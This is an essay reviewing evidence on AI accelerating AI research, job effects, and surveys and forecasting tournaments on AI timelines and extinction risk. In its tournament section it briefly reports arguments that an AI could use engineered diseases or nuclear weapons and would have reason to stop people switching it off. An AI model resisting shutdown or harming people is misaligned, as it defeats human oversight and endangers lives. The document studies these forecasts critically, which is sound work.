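Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, so a model could pass half of METR's hour-long tests and still slow down an expert on familiar code. The slowdown result is out of date as a description of AI in late 2026, and it covers only 16 people and models that are now far behind. The finding about self-reports has aged better. These programmers overrated AI by a factor of about 1.5 on work they had just done.

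METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
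| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so both groups' results are consistent with no effect. METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by declining. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken them.

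The missing tasks matter because AI probably helps most with them. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The true saving is 20%, but if the programmer withholds those two tasks, the trial would measure 5%. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR therefore thinks its estimate is likely a lower bound, but calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the real gain.

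That argument assumes programmers can tell in advance where AI will help, which the first trial gave some reason to doubt. TFD (2026) checked this with the new data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimates a 12% speed-up on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. So by late 2025 their predictions were somewhat informative, which supports METR's reading, though 12% is still a modest gain. The estimate for the programmer who benefited most is 25%.

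By early 2026 AI was probably saving experienced programmers some time, but nobody had a good measurement of how much. As the tools improve, it gets harder to find programmers willing to work without them in a control group. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

### What the AI companies' records show

AI companies can't easily run such trials on themselves either, but they keep records, and their staff work with models that nobody else has yet.

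Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although the company was automating some parts of the work. According to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

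That 88% appears to be what is left after the 11.9%. If so, it covers everything from a one-word correction to a change that a person mostly wrote, and it doesn't measure how much human time the changes took. The 75% is no more informative. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has since called it "meaningless" because AI now influences every piece of code the company touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He pointed instead to a one-third fall in rollbacks, which is closer to a measure of useful work because programmers roll back a change when it has caused trouble.

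DeepMind did not detect an acceleration, but its evidence is too limited to rule one out. The company surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked an internal index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, which is 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it, but a few months of noisy data could also hide a real speed-up of that size.

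METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, based partly on the company's in-house capability index, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica adds that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The 1.4 fits the suggestion that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

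Anthropic staff reported a far bigger effect in informal polls, where those using its best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's productivity gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the whole company. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says AI is speeding up the research but it is hard to say exactly how much.

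OpenAI used a better question, asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. OpenAI presents this as a sign of how much researchers value the tools, but it can also be used to make a rough estimate of productivity. If researchers would give up 40% of their team to keep the agents, they think six people with agents are worth ten without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. The trade was hypothetical, but 1.7 is still much nearer to METR's figure for Anthropic than to the 12 in Anthropic's polls.

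OpenAI also reports that its agents help more with some research tasks than others. Between March and October, their success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. But they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

### Choosing the right experiment

Much of research is deciding what to try, a skill researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes an attempt to measure one part of taste, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

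The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems. In each, the model being tested proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent builds and runs it, and the model reads the results and decides what to do next. The coding agent is always the same, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Work stops after 40 hours on an H100 (a chip widely used for AI) or 120 hours of elapsed time. The benchmark compares the model with the best human attempt on each problem. The human attempts came from 24 experts, with at least two working on each problem.

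The score is a ratio of computing time, so a researcher who reaches the expert's result with half the computing time has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run. With only eight problems, the interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model may be only slightly better than the experts or more than four times as good.

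Sherburn reports that the best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Sherburn measured the same models by the quality of their final results, the doubling time stayed at 14.6 months. Both can be right, because late in a project each further improvement usually takes more computing than the last. If an expert reaches 70 points after 40 hours, and a model gets there in 17 and finishes on 74, the model is more than twice as efficient but only four points better. The three-month doubling is therefore a weak basis for extrapolation. The level that Opus 5.5 has reached is a more reliable finding, and a surprising one, because people often name experimental judgement as the thing AI lacks.

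TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, though, and research taste also includes choosing the problem. Models do worse at that. In August 2026 Anthropic published a separate benchmark called TASTE, made of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had judged which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with those judgments 77% of the time. Models agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

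In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed six models the research literature up to 2025, asked for proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of them with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A model whose ideas were better than the field's would also score poorly by this method, so TASTE is the more convincing of the two.

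### How these findings fit together

Staff who feel 12 times as productive, a company whose progress has doubled and another that can't detect any acceleration may all be reporting honestly. Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by much less:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the work as a whole goes 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast. The one-half is an assumption, because no company has published the real share. But there is certainly some work that AI doesn't speed up. Experiments take time to run on a limited supply of chips, and people at DeepMind still choose the research directions, plan the experiments and work out why a training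 run has gone wrong.

TasteVal has only eight problems, but it matters because better-chosen experiments would shrink the part of the work that faster programming doesn't speed up. If the other half of the work consisted entirely of experiments, and AI got the same results from them with 2.3 times less computing, the overall speed-up would rise from 1.85 to about 3.9. Nobody has shown that this efficiency carries over from 40 chip-hours to the much larger experiments behind a new model, and the figures for Anthropic and Google suggest that it hasn't yet.

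Google's statements are harder to reconcile. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that he also credited it with the faster pace of releases. About six weeks earlier, DeepMind had attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

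Part of the difference comes from how people use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Some use it for AI that designs its successor without human help. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that assists with the next model, which is compatible with people working on 88% of code changes. Pichai had said in October that Google was "pretty far from the end state". Timing may also explain some of the difference, because DeepMind's code figures stop in September and DeepMind released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November.

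That still leaves two explanations for much the same gains, and each suited the context in which it was given. DeepMind used the October finding to rate the risk from self-accelerating research as low, and the November interview came while investors were worrying about Alphabet's plan to spend some $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects this year. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu did not say how large the effect was. The October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements, but only for the months it covers.

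### Scientists and jobs

Outside the AI companies, the evidence is mostly surveys and employment statistics. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. METR's first trial is a reason not to take such estimates at face value, especially when a company that sells AI helped collect them.

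About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. If AI helps scientists think up and write out hypotheses faster but not test them faster, untested ideas will accumulate. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

Employment data show no mass replacement of workers. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Whether AI is reducing employment among young people is still an open question. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. France's central bank reports that permanent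 hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else is at least partly responsible.

Employment figures are a late and ambiguous sign of what AI can do. A firm whose programmers become more productive may hire fewer of them, or it may hire more because software has become cheaper to make.

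### Do institutions set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted something like this pattern in *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate stages, and argue that each has its own speed. They often compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

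Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the view, with changes, in November 2026. They now call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they do not assume this will lead to superintelligence. They still hold that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks where somebody can check the answer and its abilities on open-ended work. On this basis they propose a programme of institutional reform, and they call society's resilience, its ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

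There is good evidence at present that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended work. Models are proving famous conjectures but do little better than chance at picking the more promising of two research proposals. They are still making progress on open-ended work, and OpenAI's figures for longer research tasks nearly tripled in seven months. AI research may also be one of the easier kinds of work for AI, since much of it aims to improve a number that a computer can check, such as a loss or a test score. If so, AI could speed up its own development long before it can do open-ended work such as running a hospital well.

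People who expect faster change can also point to OpenAI's revenue, which reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Customers don't triple their spending on something useless, and many of these customers are the slow-moving organisations that are supposed to be holding AI back. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a survey because it shows what customers will pay for.

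OpenAI's revenue is weaker evidence of how fast AI is becoming more useful. The company also reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned, and some of its customers might not pay the full cost of what they use. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI disputes that growth has stalled, and customers may have gone to its rivals. Still, its sales didn't visibly rise during those months, although its models were settling major open problems in mathematics. Revenue of $50 billion a year is also less than 0.05% of the world economy.

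So Kapoor and colleagues seem to be right, for now, about the economy as a whole. Their argument is weakest where AI doesn't need an outside institution to adopt it. AI companies adopt their own models immediately. In October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. The pace of AI research therefore depends on a few organisations that are trying hard to remove every bottleneck, and slow adoption by hospitals, schools and banks will do little to hold it back. Slow adoption also does little to prevent some kinds of harm, because someone can use a model to break into a company's computers whether or not that company has adopted AI.

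## What surveys of AI researchers measure

Productivity trials and revenue figures describe current AI, so people who want to know what it might become often ask the researchers who build it. The best-known survey of these researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four times since 2016. When journalists report that AI researchers put the risk of human extinction at 5% or 10%, the number often comes from this survey.

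AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

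These answers were 21 months old when they were published. The longest time horizon on METR's chart grew about 18-fold between December 2024 and February 2026, so the respondents might well answer differently today.

The 2023 round is the one to examine because Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe its methods in detail in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They wrote to about 20,000 authors, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15% among working addresses. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey to about 16 minutes.

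### How individual guesses become a date

The survey asks when HLMI (machines that outdo people at every task) would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt it. The date comes out in four steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.
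2. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, which gives that person's probability for every year.
3. They average everybody's probabilities for each year.
4. They find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t, the combined forecast is:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

In 2023, with 1,714 people answering, F(t) reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

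The 2047 date is the year by which the researchers' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, not the year by which half of them expected it. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 80%, 40% and 30%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think it will probably take longer. The median is 40%, so using it instead of the average would give a later date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the curve-fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls like this. A gamma distribution always climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never come. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, and found that the exact figure made no difference.

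The form of the question made a bigger difference. Respondents asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published estimate of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

An even larger gap appeared when a different random group answered a question about jobs instead of tasks. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 774 people who answered gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI. But jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions included an instruction to ignore it.

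Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about jobs had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably led them to give later dates. Whatever the cause, people gave answers many decades apart to two nearly equivalent questions, so a single date from this survey deserves little trust.

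Changes over time are more informative, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost the same.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the roughly 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had very similar views to the rest, so the wider pool doesn't explain the shift. Researchers in 2022 evidently did not foresee the progress of those months, which is a reason to expect the date to move again.

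### The extinction questions

In 2023 each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period:

- from future AI advances: median 5%, with 47% of 1,321 people answering 10% or more;
- from human inability to control future advanced AI systems: median 10%, with 51% of 661 people answering 10% or more;
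- from future AI advances within the next 100 years: median 5%, with 41% of 655 people answering 10% or more.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the first question. Means are far higher than medians here because a sizeable minority gives very high answers, and no one can offset them by answering below zero. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave an answer of at least 25%, which would make the mean at least 6.5% even if everyone else answered zero.

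The dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) come from averaging respondents' probabilities. The same method applied to extinction gives the mean, about 18%, whereas 10% is the median. Neither is the correct figure, but someone who quotes "2042" and "10%" together is mixing two methods.

The median estimate was 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI, but 5% for extinction caused by AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely. Much of the gap comes from rounding. People tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. In the group asked about AI advances in general, 47% did so, compared with 51% in the group asked about losing control. A difference that small between random groups of this size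 could be due to chance.

Researchers became only slightly more worried, but for the same reason, the latest results make the increase look larger. The median for the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, the share answering 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%.

In 2023, nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The extremely bad outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean should if anything have been higher than 16.2%, because respondents were assuming HLMI and the outcome included disasters other than extinction. It was probably lower because they had to divide the probability among five outcomes.

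None of the questions is about extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025, Grace lists this as a limitation and says there is some evidence that extinction accounts for only a small part of what respondents had in mind. For example, some wrote in other dangers. A headline saying that researchers see a 10% chance of extinction leaves out half of the question.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 34% said faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower, and 29% preferred the current speed. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 83%, compared with 46% and 43% for the two scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. In a separate survey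 of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, because someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about things that are already happening.

### Who answered, and who didn't

The most common objection is that the 15% response rate is poor, but Grace replies that it is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and its results suggest a rate of around 10% for a mailing list of this size. The separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers had a response rate of 4%.

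That shows the survey was competently run, but it doesn't show that the other 85% agree with those who answered. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. For the same to be true of half of everyone invited, about 49% of the people who didn't answer would have to agree:

(0.50 − 0.15 × 0.58) / 0.85 = 0.49

So if non-respondents were only ten percentage points less likely to give such an answer, the true median would be below 5%. It wouldn't fall to zero, but the exact figure depends on how non-respondents would have answered.

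To reduce the risk of a skewed sample, AI Impacts paid respondents $50, sent several reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also compared 369 people who had answered with 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. People from Asia were also less likely to respond. Researchers who had studied there expected HLMI sooner and gave higher extinction risks, so this imbalance would make the survey's HLMI forecasts too late and its risk estimates too low. The comparison covers only public facts such as workplace and citations, so it can't show whether people who answered held different opinions from otherwise similar people who didn't.

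The survey had three versions of the extinction question, and each respondent saw only one. That is why only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered the version about extinction within 100 years. The objection that the rest refused to answer is therefore mistaken. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% in a worst case where the least worried 5% dropped out and the next least worried 5% skipped the extinction question.

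Self-selection could also have skewed the result, because some people already worried about AI were keener to take part. A few even wrote to check that like-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts looked separately at those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was also 5%, which is good evidence that the result didn't come from people who were already deeply worried about AI.

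However, this weakens the case for treating the 5% as expert opinion. If people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer probably depends little on their expertise.

### Experts on what?

Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences know how to build and test models. That knowledge is relevant to whether AI will become much more capable and, to some extent, how soon. It is far less relevant to whether a hostile AI could make a biological weapon or whether governments would shut it down in time. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth.

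Even on capability, the forecasts have a mixed record. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which puts the mathematics in the mid-2040s at the earliest. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The survey's milestone ruled out human help, and Alpöge guided Claude for part of that proof, but few of the respondents can have expected AI to come this close so soon.

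*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises two further problems. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so there is no way to check whose probabilities are reliable. And people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about how far the field will get. If so, the survey's dates for HLMI would be too early even if the respondents were representative of AI researchers.

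Grace gives two reasons for asking researchers anyway. The first is that people used to say nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false. That seems right, and it is the survey's most secure finding. The second is that any AI policy involves a guess about the future, so it is better to have the guesses of several thousand informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a fair argument for listening to researchers, but it gives no reason to think the risk is 5% rather than 0.5% or 30%.

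### Five per cent, or one in 15 million

The most troubling evidence about such numbers comes from an experiment on members of the public. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, asked American college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Those who had to give a percentage typically said 5%. In another version, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The typical answer was now about 1 in 15 million. As 5% is 1 in 20, the gap is:

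15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000

The lower number isn't a reliable measure of what people believe. Someone who answers 1 in 15 million is rating extinction by AI as 50 times less likely than the lightning death they have just read about, and few people are likely to have carefully thought-out reasons for that. The second version also changed both the form of the answer and the examples shown beforehand, so we can't tell which change mattered more. The simplest explanation is that most of these people had no settled probability in mind and worked one out from the information in the question.

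AI Impacts thinks this effect is unlikely to have changed AI researchers' answers much. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which nobody would choose to represent a tiny probability. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more occasion to compare it with other rare dangers, gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of respondents who hadn't. Grace also says she knows of only one observation of the effect.

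These are good reasons to doubt that researchers' answers would fall by a factor of 750,000, but weaker reasons to trust the 5% figure. Changes in the survey's wording never moved the median by more than a factor of two, but every version asked for a percentage, so the survey couldn't show whether asking for odds would change the answers. The public, the researchers who had hardly thought about the matter and the researchers as a whole also all gave 5%, which is suspicious. People may simply choose that number when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts already assigns its wordings at random, so it could test this by asking some researchers for odds.

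### Different people, different numbers

In February 2026, the organisers of an upcoming summit on existential risk surveyed the attendees, most of them leading figures in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
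|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

The questions aren't identical. The safety leaders' question had a deadline of 2100, and the Harvard organisers added a remark about AI developing unimpeded. The researchers' question had no deadline, which should have made their figure higher relative to the safety leaders', but the safety leaders' figure was still more than twice as high.

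People who work on AI safety have usually thought harder about the danger than other researchers. But they also chose the work because they already believed the danger was serious, so their estimates would be above average even if they had learned nothing from further study. In the survey of researchers, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates that were similar to or only somewhat higher than those of people who hadn't. Much of the gap between 10% and 25% therefore probably reflects who goes into the field. The Harvard audience is a clearer example of this selection effect, because its members had all chosen to attend and gave their answers before the event began.

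Agreement between groups can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' in 2024. Models are trained on text in which people discuss and quote such estimates, so their answer more likely reflects those discussions than provides independent support for the figure.

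Pollsters often use words instead of numbers when they ask the general public about risk. Kommersant's *Politico: 63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса* covers a poll of 2,100 American adults in September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation had put the subject in the news. Of those polled, 17% said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The headline figure of 63% is the sum of these groups, but a "moderate" risk might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another.

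A looser definition of disaster can also produce alarming results. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. They took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views in light of the group's. The study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Forecasting panels use a threshold of more than 800 million deaths, and a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion.

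Differences between groups can have causes other than question wording or who is most afraid. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared August polls of the company's staff and of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The staff's view deserves to be taken seriously because they work with models that outsiders haven't seen. However, they have also staked their careers, and often their savings, on AI progressing quickly, which may bias their answers.

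A survey can't separate those two influences, but later events can. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months after the poll. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize and is only one field of science, but on this question the staff now look closer to the truth than the public. No comparable event has tested the 5%, 10% or 25% figures.

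## What experts and superforecasters predict, and why they disagree

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey spent about 16 minutes on it and received a flat $50. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a four-month exercise that rewarded participants for doing it well. It recruited 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and tried to persuade each other.

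### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 59 questions, some about the next few years and others running to 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. They forecast alone at first. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later mixed the two. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

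Accuracy about 2100 is hard to reward because nobody will know the answer for decades. For dates after 2030, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored best. The reasoning was that if careful thought brings people nearer the truth, the best way to predict what other careful people will say is to think carefully yourself. But if everybody shares a mistake, this method rewards predicting that mistake. The Institute also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

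Rose Hadshar's article, written with the Institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. Catastrophe has its usual meaning of more than 10% of people dying within five years, and extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
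| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' figures come from only about 30 people, because most of the 80 experts specialised in other dangers. The tournament's median forecasts for human extinction by 2100 from any cause were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. These are easy to confuse with the AI figures. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, gave them as the AI figures when speaking from memory in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

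The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely they thought it that an AI catastrophe would kill almost everyone, and the results are close, at 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. People who gave low numbers often argued that killing everybody would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down. This is a good argument against extinction, but it can't explain most of the gap between the groups, because they disagreed nearly as much about catastrophe.

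The less worried participants pointed to the poor record of past predictions about AI, and expected people to defend themselves and governments to regulate AI. The more worried ones replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and might need to succeed only once.

Doubts about when AGI will arrive explain part of the gap. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times afterwards, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do once it existed.

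Superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk but still favored putting resources into reducing it. When the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the various dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the questionnaire after the tournament, when they divided a hypothetical $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI risk as underfunded relative to its size.

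### Why neither side persuaded the other

The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even though the Institute paid for persuasive arguments.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that forecasters did not move towards each other because they looked for confirmation of what they already thought instead of weighing evidence methodically. This would be especially likely on questions so distant that forecasters will never be proved wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and overestimated how worried other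 people were about the long run.

The second finding suggests bias. The first is weaker evidence, since anyone who sincerely thinks the danger will come with much more capable AI would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Superforecasters don't have to worry about embarrassment in 2100 either, so the explanation could apply equally to them.

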